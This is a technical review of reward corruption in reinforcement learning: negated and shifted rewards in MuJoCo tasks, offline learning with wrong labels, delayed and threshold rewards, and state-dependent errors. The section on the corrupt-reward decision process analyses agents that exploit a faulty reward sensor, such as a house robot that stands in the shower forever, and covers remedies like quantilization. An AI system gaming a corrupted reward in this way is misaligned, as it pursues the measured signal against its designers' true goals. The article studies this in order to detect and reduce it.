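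Negating only the speed term preserves part of the original reward's ranking of behaviors. At any given speed, HalfCheetah still earns more reward by using less effort, so it learns to run backward efficiently. Standing still also continues to earn more than thrashing on the spot.

If the experimenter negates the control cost instead, the robot still gains by running forward but wastes power. The observed reward then exceeds the true reward by twice the control cost, which is at most 1.2 points a step on HalfCheetah. The policy with the highest observed return therefore falls short of the best true return by at most this amount. On Hopper the limit is 0.006 points a step, or 6 points over a full episode, which is too little to notice when scores are in the thousands.

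### Liu and colleagues' reward shifts

Liu and colleagues describe their robustness test as flipping the incentive to move forward. The procedure doesn't negate any term, however. It adds a bonus to every reward that is zero or negative:

r′ = r + δ if r ≤ 0, and r′ = r otherwise

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) trained on the corrupted reward r′ and scored on the true reward r. They drew δ from a Gaussian with a variance of 0.1 and a mean they called the reward-shift radius. When they trained the algorithm SAC on HalfCheetah with a mean bonus of 3, a moderate reward for randomness in the policy gave better true scores than none, but too much made them worse.

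With a radius of 3, the corruption rewards standing still more than running backward. A HalfCheetah that stands still with its motors off receives 3 points a step. One that runs backward at 2 m/s and half power receives 0.85 on average, and one that runs forward at the same speed receives 1.85.

Walker2d has a survival bonus of 1, so its reward only reaches zero at a backward speed of about 1 m/s. Walking backward just above that speed earns a reward of almost 3 per step, as much as walking forward at 2 m/s.

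Liu and colleagues compare a robust form of PPO with the same algorithm plus a step they add to remove potential-based shaping from the reward. They train both with two regularizers, one that rewards entropy (randomness in the policy) and one that penalizes KL divergence (distance from a reference policy). Each cell gives the robust baseline's true return, then their method's, both averaged over five seeds.

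| Task and regularizer | Trained on the true reward | Trained with a shift radius of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, entropy | 2,905 / 3,215 | 1,187 / 2,288 |
| Hopper, KL | 2,882 / 3,249 | 1,519 / 2,638 |
| Walker2d, entropy | 2,862 / 3,386 | −260 / −188 |
| Walker2d, KL | 2,677 / 3,577 | 525 / 734 |
| HalfCheetah, entropy | 1,387 / 1,626 | −314 / −138 |
| HalfCheetah, KL | 1,583 / 3,288 | −129 / −110 |
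| Humanoid, entropy | 463 / 506 | 379 / 446 |
| Humanoid, KL | 373 / 418 | 326 / 366 |

On Walker2d with the entropy regularizer, both agents failed at the task, though −188 is better than −260. A robot that stood still for the whole episode would have scored about 1,000. The negative totals show that the robots moved backward, since the survival bonus is positive and the control cost is tiny. If the baseline's episodes lasted the full 1,000 steps, its average speed was about 1.26 m/s backward, close to the speed at which the bonus is largest.

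The HalfCheetah scores look like those of a robot that barely moves. A true return of −138 is −0.14 a step, which slight motor movement would explain, whereas running backward at 2 m/s would lower the return by more than 2,000 points. If nearly every step earned the bonus, the observed return was about 2,860, well above the 1,626 that the same method earned on the true reward. So these agents may have learned the wrong objective very well. Their observed returns would show whether they did.

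Among HalfCheetah policies whose rewards never rise above zero, the observed reward is on average the true reward plus 3, so both rank these policies the same way. The method with the higher true score would then also have the higher observed score, and it may lead because it is better at maximizing the corrupted reward rather than at resisting the corruption. That would fit how the method works. It removes a shaping term, which doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the agent can't learn from this that forward is the right direction.

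Liu and colleagues also restored the removed shaping term step by step on Walker2d, and the score fell from −188 to −197, −207, −252 and −260. They take this as evidence that removing the term causes the improvement. It probably does, but the agents being compared all walk the wrong way.

A fast enough run earns more than standing still, even under the corrupted HalfCheetah reward. With the KL regularizer, the paper's method had earned 3.3 points a step on the true reward, compared with 3 for standing still. An agent that ran that well would still earn more than one standing still after the corruption, yet training ended at −110. Standing still is much easier to discover than a fast run, so the bonus can stop an agent from exploring further before it learns to run.

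The Hopper results are the best evidence for the method, which kept 71% of its clean score with the entropy regularizer, while the baseline kept 41%. Hopping backward at 1 m/s without falling is probably hard for a one-legged robot, so it may seldom have collected the bonus. The corruption should hardly matter on Humanoid, because the survival bonus there is 5 points a step and the robot would have to move backward at about 4 m/s before its reward reached zero. The corrupted reward is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in Humanoid scores.

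In their Reacher experiment, Liu and colleagues train the arm on the original reward and move the target when they test it. This measures how well the policy copes with new target positions, not what it learns from a wrong reward. With the target moved by 0.1, the baseline scored −6.05 and their method −5.85, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

### Corruption chosen by an adversary

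An adversary would choose the most damaging corruption within some limit instead of drawing one at random. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark that includes disturbed rewards in MuJoCo tasks, therefore treats random disturbances as the easy setting and adversarial ones as the hard one. The worst case is useful because a policy that does well there does at least as well under every other corruption within the same limit.

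The robust baseline in the reward-shift experiments is based on the idea that a regularized policy is also the best policy against an imagined adversary who lowers the rewards but is penalized for moving them far from their original values. Husain and colleagues prove this. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) likewise describes regularized training as a game between two players and works out which changed rewards the policy can withstand.

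For the entropy regularizer, the derivation by Liu and colleagues gives the adversary's choice explicitly. Up to a constant in each state, the worst-case reward is

r − λ log π(a|s)

where λ is the weight of the regularizer and π(a|s) is the probability density of the action. The adversary thus takes most from the actions the policy favours.

The formula also shows how small these changes are. If λ is the entropy coefficient listed for Walker2d, it is 0.01. For a Gaussian policy with six motors, log π differs by 3 between the most likely action and one that is a standard deviation away on every motor. The imagined adversary would therefore change the difference between the two actions' rewards by only 0.03 points. There is no particular reason to expect a policy trained against such an adversary to withstand a bonus of 3.

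### Wrong labels in recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded steps. Agents trained this way sometimes do well even when every reward has the wrong sign. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested five algorithms on the Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah recordings in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. It replaced the rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negated true rewards.

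The table gives episode lengths for one of the algorithms, ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic). "Random" recordings come from an untrained policy and "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. In the last column, the agent trained on true rewards but without the recorded steps in which the robot falls.

| Recordings | Length in the data | True rewards | Zeros | Random rewards | Negated rewards | True rewards, falls removed |
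|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 | 567 |
| Hopper, medium | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 | 840 |
| Walker2d, random | 20 | 228 | 231 | 150 | 215 | 189 |
| Walker2d, medium | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 | 990 |

The Hopper agent trained with negated rewards stayed upright for 959 steps, although it learned from a policy that fell after 22. Long episodes don't prove that the robot hopped forward, but Li and colleagues also found high true returns with wrong rewards on both Hopper datasets and on the medium Walker2d data. Some of these returns were higher than with the true rewards.

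Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism. An offline agent can't check what happens outside the recorded situations, so many offline algorithms assign low values to actions that might take it there. Suppose a Hopper earns 3 points a step and the experimenter negates them. At γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth −3 / (1 − 0.99) = −300. An online agent such as PPO learns that falling is better because it ends the losses. But Li and colleagues removed falls from the data with wrong rewards, so the offline agent has none to learn from. ATAC can push the value of unfamiliar actions down towards a floor, here −600. Staying up, at −300, then looks better.

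Pessimism gives a good policy only if few of the policies that stay close to the data are bad. In most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, long episodes also have high returns, because the robot keeps collecting reward until it falls. Negating the reward reverses the ranking of all policies, but the agent effectively chooses only among those that stay close to the data. If all of these are good, even the worst of them gets a high true score.

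The explanation correctly predicts where the effect disappears. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so surviving doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than a policy that copied the recorded actions. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, which mix recordings of many policies, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with true rewards. On expert recordings of HalfCheetah and Walker2d, all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards, since staying close to the data meant copying an expert.

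Part of the effect comes from the experimental set-up. Removing the falls lengthened episodes on the random Hopper data from 79 to 567 steps even with true rewards, so the wrong rewards don't account for the whole increase to 959. Li and colleagues also tuned the level of pessimism in most of the algorithms, separately for each dataset and reward type, and picked the settings with the best true scores. The true reward therefore helped select the agents trained on wrong rewards, although it wasn't used to train them.

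Other algorithms were less robust. On the random Hopper data with negated rewards, implicit Q-learning (IQL) lasted 12 steps and conservative Q-learning only 6. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) nevertheless found that IQL withstood three of four types of data corruption better than other algorithms. It attributes this to weighted imitation. IQL copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that seem to work well, so a wrong reward changes the weights but doesn't introduce new actions. The paper's guarantee for IQL doesn't cover negating every reward, because it assumes that the total corruption grows more slowly than the dataset.

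A good score on corrupted offline data can thus reflect the recordings more than the algorithm. Li and colleagues suggest training on zero, random and negated rewards as a control, and they turn the worst of the three true returns into a measure of how much the data help:

best return / (best return − worst return with wrong rewards)

If the best possible score is 100 and the worst of the three controls scores 80, the measure is 100 / 20 = 5. A score of 85 with noisy rewards on these data is weak evidence that a method tolerates noise, because an agent with useless rewards gets 80.

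### Sign errors as real faults

Negating every reward models a programmer passing a cost to code that expects a reward, and negating the speed term models measuring speed along an axis that points the wrong way. Both mistakes are easy to make. An ordinary fault seems unlikely to flip the sign independently at every step, though an adversary could do it.

Sign errors in a large term are also easy to catch, because one short video will show the HalfCheetah running backward or the Hopper throwing itself to the ground. A reward that is right most of the time and wrong only in some situations would be harder to notice, since the robot could look competent for much of training. A negated control cost on Hopper is the sign error most likely to go unnoticed, because the robot still hops forward and loses at most 6 points an episode.

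## Delayed and sparse rewards

Some corruption schemes change when the agent receives its reward. If the full reward still arrives eventually, the delay mainly tests credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Withholding reward until the robot passes a threshold is a harsher change, because it can alter which behaviour is best.

The usual schemes are:

- K-step delay: the agent receives nothing for K − 1 steps, then the sum of the last K true rewards.
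- Episodic reward: the agent receives the whole true return on the last step and nothing before it.
- Threshold reward: the agent receives 1 on every step beyond some mark, such as 5 units from the start, and 0 on all other steps.

### Late payment and the end of the episode

K-step delay includes every true reward once, as long as the wrapper also delivers the reward accumulated in an unfinished block when the episode ends. The undiscounted return of every episode therefore stays the same, and so does the ranking of policies by that return. The same is true of episodic reward.

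If a fall cancels the reward accumulated since the last delivery, the scheme penalizes falling by that amount. At K = 20, a Hopper that earns 3 points a step loses about 29 points per fall on average. With longer blocks, the penalty can determine which policy ranks higher. The table shows this for the two Hopper policies from earlier, A (3 points a step, falls after 400 steps) and B (stands still for 1,000 steps at 1 point a step). Policy C hops like A but never falls.

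| Scheme | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reward, undiscounted | 1,200 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Any K-step delay or episodic reward, remainder paid | 1,200 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| K = 250, a fall cancels the remainder | 750 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Episodic reward, a fall cancels the payment | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Prompt reward, γ = 0.99 | 295 | 100 | 300 |
| K = 20, remainder paid, γ = 0.99 | 267 | 91 | 272 |
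| Episodic reward, remainder paid, γ = 0.99 | 21.8 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

A plain lag, in which each reward arrives n steps late, has the same weakness. If undelivered rewards are lost when the episode ends, A, which hops, loses 3n points and B, which stands still, loses n, so hopping scores higher only when n is below 100. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) avoids this problem by defining the lag so that all outstanding rewards arrive at the last step.

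### Discounting

Even when the agent receives every reward, discounting makes late ones worth less. At γ = 0.99 and K = 20, the first reward in a block arrives 19 steps late and is worth 0.99¹⁹ = 0.83 of its undelayed value, while the last arrives on time. A robot that earns the same amount on every step loses about 9% of its discounted return, whatever that amount is, so the delay doesn't change how steady gaits rank against each other.

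Delaying rewards may change the ranking of policies with uneven gaits. Suppose one policy earns 1 point on the first step of each block and another earns 1.1 points on the last. Without the delay, these rewards are worth 1 and 0.91 when discounted to the start of the block, so the first policy ranks higher. With the delay, both rewards arrive on the same step, so the second policy ranks higher. In this case, the delay brings the ranking closer to the one given by the undiscounted scores that papers report.

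Episodic reward causes a much bigger distortion on tasks with early termination, as the last row of the table shows. Policy A falls after 400 steps, so it receives its reward 600 steps sooner than C, and its discounted return is 166 times as large. A Hopper that earns 3 points a step would maximize its discounted return by falling after about 100 steps. So at γ = 0.99 an episodic reward is misspecified on Hopper and Walker2d, even though it preserves every undiscounted return. On HalfCheetah, all rewards arrive at step 1,000, so discounting shrinks them equally.

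An experimenter could compensate by dividing each reward by γ once for every step of delay, which would multiply the first reward of a 1,000-step episode by about 23,000. Raising the discount factor is more practical. At γ = 0.999, the Hopper gains nothing by falling before the step limit. Trained agents may not exactly follow the incentive to fall, because their observations leave out the time step and programs differ in how they treat the step limit.

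### Why credit assignment gets harder

Under K-step delay with K = 20, a Hopper that earns 3 points a step receives 0 on most steps and 60 on every twentieth. The same action in the same state can bring either amount, depending on the position in the block and on what the robot did earlier, and the observation includes neither. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) therefore classify episodic reward as a partially observable problem in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. The agent doesn't need a memory to behave well, because delay doesn't change which policy earns the most undiscounted reward, but it has to learn from rewards that it can't predict from its observations.

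Each delayed reward also combines the effects of many actions. If the true rewards vary independently with standard deviation s, the sum of 20 rewards has a standard deviation of about 4.5s, and the sum of 1,000 about 32s. This makes it hard to detect an action that improves its own reward by s. The rewards of the other actions act as noise when estimating the effect of any one action, even though the wrapper adds no random numbers.

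PPO's usual advantage estimate gives a reward 19 steps away a weight of 0.31, and one 100 steps away a weight of 0.002. The rest of the information has to come through the value network, whose input doesn't include the time until the next reward. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) describes how delay biases methods that learn from their own value estimates and gives high variance to methods that wait for the full return. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that discounting makes this worse, because actions close to a reward get a stronger learning signal whether or not they caused it.

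Evolution strategies perturb a policy's weights and compare total returns. They don't use the rewards from individual steps, so delaying rewards within an episode doesn't affect them if the total is undiscounted. Gangwani and colleagues note that these methods usually need more data.

### How much delay agents tolerate

Gangwani and colleagues found that SAC did progressively worse on two MuJoCo tasks as K grew. With episodic reward, it learned nothing useful on any of their locomotion tasks, including HalfCheetah. Falling in HalfCheetah can't make the reward arrive sooner, so the difficulty of credit assignment is enough to make SAC fail, even without any change in the policy ordering.

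A simple delay did far less damage in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* by Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020). They delayed rewards by up to 100 steps on four simulated tasks and trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes with five seeds. On the cartpole, walker and quadruped tasks, performance dropped clearly only as the delay approached 100 steps. On the humanoid task, it dropped at much shorter delays. Both algorithms were more sensitive to delays in observations or actions, which they tested only up to 20 steps.

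Delaying each reward by 100 steps is a much milder test than giving a single reward every 100 steps. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that the agent can still trace a late reward to the action that caused it. Another likely reason is that a lag keeps the rewards separate. In a steady walk, the reward from 100 steps ago also resembles the current one, so the agent loses little by confusing them.

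### Spreading the return back over the episode

Most remedies train the agent on a substitute reward for each step, built from the delayed total. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced return decomposition, in which a recurrent network processes the episode and, after every step, predicts the final return. The substitute reward for a step is the change in that prediction. If a stumble lowers the predicted return from 2,000 to 1,500, the agent immediately receives a reward of −500 for that step.

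On a simple test task outside MuJoCo, raising the reward delay from 10 to 35 made Q-learning take 5.8 times as long to learn, and a Monte Carlo method, which learns from full returns, 4.6 times as long. RUDDER took only 9% longer.

Gangwani and colleagues use a simpler rule that needs no extra network. The guidance reward for an action in a state is the average return of all past episodes that contain that state and action. States almost never repeat in MuJoCo, so each step gets the return of its own episode, rescaled between 0 and 1, and the value network does the averaging. With five seeds, SAC with guidance rewards learned faster than the alternatives on every task.

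This rule can change the policy ordering when episodes differ in length. If past returns range from 0 to 3,000, each step of policy A earns 1,200 / 3,000 = 0.4 and each step of policy B earns 0.33. Over whole episodes, A collects 160 and B collects 333, so B ranks higher even though it only stands still. With discounting at γ = 0.99, A still ranks higher, 39 to 33. Dividing each return by the episode's length would preserve the ordering, since A's steps would earn 3 again and B's would earn 1. Ren and colleagues call this division a minor difference, which is true only if all episodes have the same length.

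Their own method, randomized return decomposition, trains a network R̂(s, a) so that its outputs add up to the return. Evaluating all 1,000 steps for every update is expensive, so the method samples m of them and scales up the sum:

loss = (return − (T/m) × sum of R̂ over the m sampled steps)²

With T = 1,000 and m = 64, sampled outputs that add up to 120 give an estimated return of 1,875. If the true return is 2,000, the error is 125.

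One total can't determine a thousand separate rewards, so many different functions fit the data. Sampling helps with this too. Ren and colleagues prove that, on average, their loss equals the loss over the full episode plus a penalty on the variance of R̂ within the episode, with weight

T² × (1/m) × (1 − (m − 1)/(T − 1))

The penalty favours smooth rewards. When m = 1 and episodes have equal lengths, the method spreads the return evenly. When m = T, the penalty disappears. In 30 runs per MuJoCo task, the method generally beat RUDDER and guidance rewards. It also usually beat a version without the penalty, so the smoothing probably helped. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still used the method as its only baseline.

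The newest results come from *SpikeCredit* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its policy is a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. The method fits a linear function of the state, the change in state and the effort to the episode's return, and a second network uses this function to divide the return among the steps. The wrapper gives the undiscounted total reward when the episode ends, whether at a fall or at the step limit, so a fall doesn't cancel the reward accumulated before it. Over five seeds, the method beat the same type of network trained on the raw episodic reward by 1,169% on Ant (a four-legged robot), 953% on Hopper, 723% on Swimmer and 1,781% on Walker2d.

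Those percentages, like those in the noise studies, are measured against a baseline that had collapsed. On Ant the method scored 1,670, which implies a baseline score of about 130. Part of the gain on Hopper and Walker2d may also come from fixing the objective. The baseline trained with γ = 0.99, so its reward favoured early falls, and spreading the return over the episode weakens that incentive. Comparisons with the clean reward are more informative. The method nearly matched the clean-reward score on Hopper and Walker2d, fell well short of it on Ant, and exceeded it by 113% on Swimmer.

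The locomotion tasks also make redistribution unusually easy. The true reward is mostly forward speed, which the observation includes, so a linear function can recover most of the reward. Yu and colleagues found that forward velocity was the dominant cue on Ant. Without the linear function, the Ant score fell to 193. A method that does well on these tasks could still fail on tasks where the final outcome can't be predicted from any single observation.

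### Rewards past a threshold

Rewarding a robot only once it passes a distance threshold discards information that later rewards don't restore. A robot that stops just short of the threshold gets the same reward as one that never moves, and a robot that stops just past it gets as much reward per step as one that keeps running. Dropout also sets rewards to zero, but it does so regardless of the robot's behaviour, so it preserves the ranking of policies.

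Suppose a HalfCheetah earns 1 point for every time step it spends beyond 5 m. One policy runs at 2 m/s for the whole episode, crosses the mark after 50 steps and collects 950 points. Another sprints at 4 m/s at full power, crosses after 25 steps, then stops with its motors off and collects 975. Under the original reward, their returns are 1,850 and 85. The second policy also scores higher on the threshold reward at γ = 0.99, so the threshold reward is a misspecified substitute for the original.

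*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* uses sparse rewards in CheetahFar and AntFar. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step beyond 5 units, while the dense versions give a reward proportional to the distance covered. The table gives returns with and without fading Gaussian noise added to the reward.

| Task | PPO | PPO with noise | SAC | SAC with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheetahFar, threshold | 22.4 | 101.4 | 4.8 | 124.0 |
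| AntFar, threshold | 4.6 | 95.0 | 25.3 | 116.9 |
| CheetahFar, dense | 297.7 | 487.3 | 291.4 | 583.3 |
| AntFar, dense | 187.2 | 713.1 | 441.8 | 637.9 |

On CheetahFar, plain SAC spent about five steps per episode beyond the mark where rewards begin. Until an agent crosses that mark by chance, it has no reward to learn from, so these scores mainly measure exploration. Noise helped about as much as random network distillation, which adds a reward bonus for unfamiliar states and scored 115.9 on CheetahFar. The size of the gains matters more than the published error bars, many of which are exactly zero.

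Threshold and dense reward scores can't be compared, because the threshold reward counts steps and the dense reward measures distance. The threshold scores also don't show whether the agents kept running after crossing the mark. Scoring the agents on the dense reward would show whether better exploration also made them run better or only got them to the mark sooner.

### Random bonuses on a sparse reward

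Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, added random bonuses to the already sparse reward in FetchSlide, a MuJoCo task in which a robot arm slides an object to a target. The agent receives −1 on each step until the object is in place and 0 afterwards. They did not test a dense version of the reward.

The agent learned with DDPG and hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts as if the target had been the place the object reached. Reportedly, about 80% of the training data consisted of relabelled steps with a reward of 0, and the bonuses affected only the other 20%. Each bonus had a fixed size and occurred with a fixed probability, either on all steps, only before success, or only after it.

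Taken alone, a bonus on all steps would add the same average amount to each step of a fixed-length episode and leave the ordering intact. The relabelled rewards didn't change, however, so the bonus altered the average difference between success and failure in the training data:

| Bonus | Average reward before success | Average reward after success | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | 1 | Baseline |
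| −1 on every step | −2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | Among the best |
| −5 on half the steps before success | −3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | Best |
| −10 on 30% of the steps before success | −4 | 0 | 4 | Second best |
| +1 on every step | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Almost no learning |

Larger or more frequent penalties than these made performance worse again. Vargas and colleagues attribute the improvement to random adversity, but the wider gap between success and failure is a simpler explanation, since a penalty of −1 on every step involves no randomness and was among the best settings. They trained with only one seed, so the order of the best settings could be chance. The damage from positive bonuses is more convincing, because it grew with their probability and has an obvious cause. With +1 on every step, an ordinary failure earns 0, the same as a relabelled success.

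### When delay is a real fault

Late rewards are often part of the task. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention medical treatments whose effects appear after hours or months, and recommendations that users may take weeks to act on. *RREDCoT* (2026) adapts RUDDER to language models that reason step by step and receive a reward only for the outcome. In these cases the late reward is correct, and an episodic MuJoCo task is a reasonable but easy model of the credit-assignment problem.

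Delay is a fault when the reward could be measured promptly but arrives late because of a slow sensor or data link. Delivering each reward a few steps late models this better than delivering the total at the end of the episode. The most damaging version discards any rewards still pending when an episode stops, because the amount of reward lost then depends on how the robot behaved. Giving reward only when the robot passes a threshold models a detector that registers only success. This objective is faulty whenever the designer also cares how far or how efficiently the robot moves.

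## Errors that depend on the state or the action

If a reward error depends on what the robot does, training steers the robot towards behaviour whose reward the error inflates. Independent noise of the same size averages out, so it doesn't steer training towards any particular behaviour.

A reward error that depends on the action can teach an agent to prefer the wrong action, even when random noise of the same size would not. Suppose an agent picks between two actions with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 for action A and 0.8 for action B. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, the average update towards A is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05. Zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 leaves that average unchanged. It raises the standard deviation of a single update only from 0.45 to 0.46, which more samples can make up for. A fixed error of −0.2 on A and +0.2 on B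 is just as large and also averages zero over the agent's choices, but the agent observes 0.8 for A and 1 for B, so the average update towards A becomes −0.05. More samples then strengthen the agent's preference for B.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove the general version. Let B be the expected discounted sum of the errors in an episode, which depends on the policy. If REINFORCE estimates the policy gradient from K episodes, the mean squared error of the estimate is

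(variance of a one-episode estimate) / K + ‖∇B‖²

Zero-mean noise adds only to the first term, which shrinks as K grows. The second term measures how fast the total error changes as the policy changes, and running more episodes does not reduce it.

The size of an error under the current policy is a poor guide to the harm it can do. For example, a faulty sensor might add 10 points a step in a posture that a HalfCheetah takes on 1% of its steps. The root-mean-square error would be 1 point, the same as for Gaussian noise with σ = 1. But if the robot learned to hold the posture, it would collect 10,000 false points an episode, nearly four times what PPO scored with a clean reward in the runs of Chen and colleagues. The noise would only give each episode's return a standard deviation of 32 points.

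### The corrupt-reward decision process

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the standard formal account of such errors. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual description of a reinforcement learning task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. To this they add a corruption function C, which turns the true reward r in state s into the observed reward:

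r′ = C(s, r)

The corruption function C(s, r) gives the same result on every visit to a state, so repeated visits don't expose an error. In one published example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. With rewards between 0 and 1, C(shower, r) = 1 for every true reward r, and C(s, r) = r in every other state. A robot that maximizes the observed reward stands in the shower forever. The false bonus that Opryshko and colleagues added to HalfCheetah is the same type of error.

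Everitt and colleagues measure regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows the task. Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Under that assumption, the worst-case regret of every agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof, in a longer version of the paper, pairs each possible world with a mirror world where the true reward is 1 − r and the corruption function produces the same observed rewards. For the house robot, a pair could look like this:

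| Activity | Observed reward | True reward | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The robot can't tell the two worlds apart. It loses 0.9 per step if it showers in the first world or bakes in the mirror world. Choosing by coin toss loses an average of 0.45 per step in either world, half the worst case.

Progress requires ruling out some corruption functions, so Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt and that the designers may know some states to be safe. They reject a limit on the size of the error because a corrupt state like the shower can show the maximum reward when the true reward is zero.

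Limiting the number of corrupt states does not guarantee low regret, even in an easy task. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. If two or more states may be corrupt, an agent that maximizes observed reward can still suffer almost the largest possible regret. So can an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximizes the expected true reward. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given its observations, but that state is corrupt in some world that fits those observations.

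### Richer data and randomization

The first remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's only evidence about the shower's reward is the sensor reading it gets while in the shower. With decoupled feedback, it can also observe the shower's reward from the kitchen, for instance by asking a person there.

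Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and each has a true reward of 0 or 1. In both states, the agent observes a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If either true reward were different, both states would have given a wrong reading, which is impossible because at most one is corrupt. The agent can therefore be certain of both rewards. An ordinary agent would observe the 0 only in the first state and the 1 only in the second. It could rule out only one of the four possible pairs of true rewards, the one where both readings are wrong.

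Regret per step goes to zero if the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so most are correct. Everitt and colleagues argue that occasional careful evaluations by a human can meet this condition. Watching an expert's actions often can't, because each action gives information only about nearby states. For a simulated robot, an experimenter could score recorded movements with a separate instrument that works in every posture.

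The second remedy, quantilization, needs no extra data. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Let κ be the share of corrupt states, and set δ = 1 − √κ. Everitt and colleagues assume that at least a share √κ of the states have a true reward that high, so corrupt states make up at most a share √κ of the agent's options. With a probability of at least 1 − √κ, the agent therefore gets a true reward of at least 1 − √κ, and its regret per step is at most

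1 − (1 − √κ)²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06.

The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. Goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1, while one corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The results are averages over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Agent | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
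| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilization, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilization, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilization, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning and quantilization have almost equal observed rewards, so the failure shows only in the true reward. All three values of δ allow the same tiles, so the differences in their results are due to chance. The averages imply that the quantilizing agent settled on the corrupt tile in roughly 15 to 26 of the 100 runs.

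Quantilization on HalfCheetah would mean choosing at random among whole policies with high observed returns, which helps only if few of those policies exploit the faulty sensor. Softmax Q-learning and PPO's action noise randomize single actions instead. This is a poor substitute, because if most actions lead to the corrupt state, random actions mostly lead there too.

### A fixed bump and fresh noise

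Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of error on their policy, a network that turns random noise into an action in a single pass. They did this on a two-dimensional bandit, a task with a single step, and not on the paper's MuJoCo tasks. The reward has eight peaks evenly spaced on a circle of radius √2 around the origin, with strong peaks alternating with weak ones half as high. The two corruption schemes are:

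- Fresh noise: r′(a) = r(a) + a new draw from N(0, σ²) each time the agent queries action a.
- Fixed bump: r′(a) = r(a) + c × r_max × exp(−‖a‖² / 2σ²), the same on every query, where r_max is the highest true reward.

σ is an amount of reward in the first formula but a distance between actions in the second, so the same σ doesn't mean the errors are equally large.

With fresh noise at σ = 0.2 and 0.3, the learned values and the policy's path to its actions stayed largely the same. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their method's smoothing, which averages the values of nearby actions. Smoothing can cancel errors that vary from one action to the next, but it does not remove a bump wider than the averaging region.

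Whether the bump changes the best action follows from the formula. The true reward at the origin is practically zero, so with r_max = 1 the observed reward there is about c. At a strong peak it is about 1 + c × exp(−1/σ²). The origin therefore beats the strong peaks when

c > 1 / (1 − exp(−1/σ²))

This threshold is 1.0 at σ = 0.3, 1.6 at σ = 1 and 9.5 at σ = 3. A wide bump is safer because it raises all actions by nearly the same amount, much like a constant. A narrow bump raises only worthless actions. When c is between 0.5 and 1, a narrow bump leaves the strong peaks highest but raises the origin above the weak ones, so an agent that only searches nearby actions could get stuck at the origin.

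### Errors in the tracked points of an imitation reward

Some rewards depend on measurements of the robot's pose. In imitation learning, for example, a robot can earn reward for matching an expert's movements, with a camera system tracking points on the robot's body. A common formula is r = exp(−αE), where E is the sum of the squared distances between the robot's tracked points and the expert's. An experimenter can isolate the effect on the reward by corrupting the tracked points but letting the policy observe the simulator's exact state.

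Take one tracked foot in two dimensions, with α = 5 and distances in metres. Suppose first that the reading jitters, with independent Gaussian errors of 0.1 m in each direction. The root-mean-square displacement is then 0.14 m. Now suppose instead that the reading is always 0.14 m off in the same direction:

| Foot position | True reward | Average reward with jitter | Reward with fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
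| Matches the expert | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.14 m off, opposite to the offset | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1 |

The errors are equally large, but only the fixed offset makes the wrong position look better. For K tracked points with jitter of standard deviation σ, the average reward is

r̄ = r^(1/v) / v^K, where v = 1 + 2ασ²

Here v = 1.1, so r̄ is nearly linear in r. Jitter of this size keeps all poses in the right order and could only change the ranking of policies with very similar returns.

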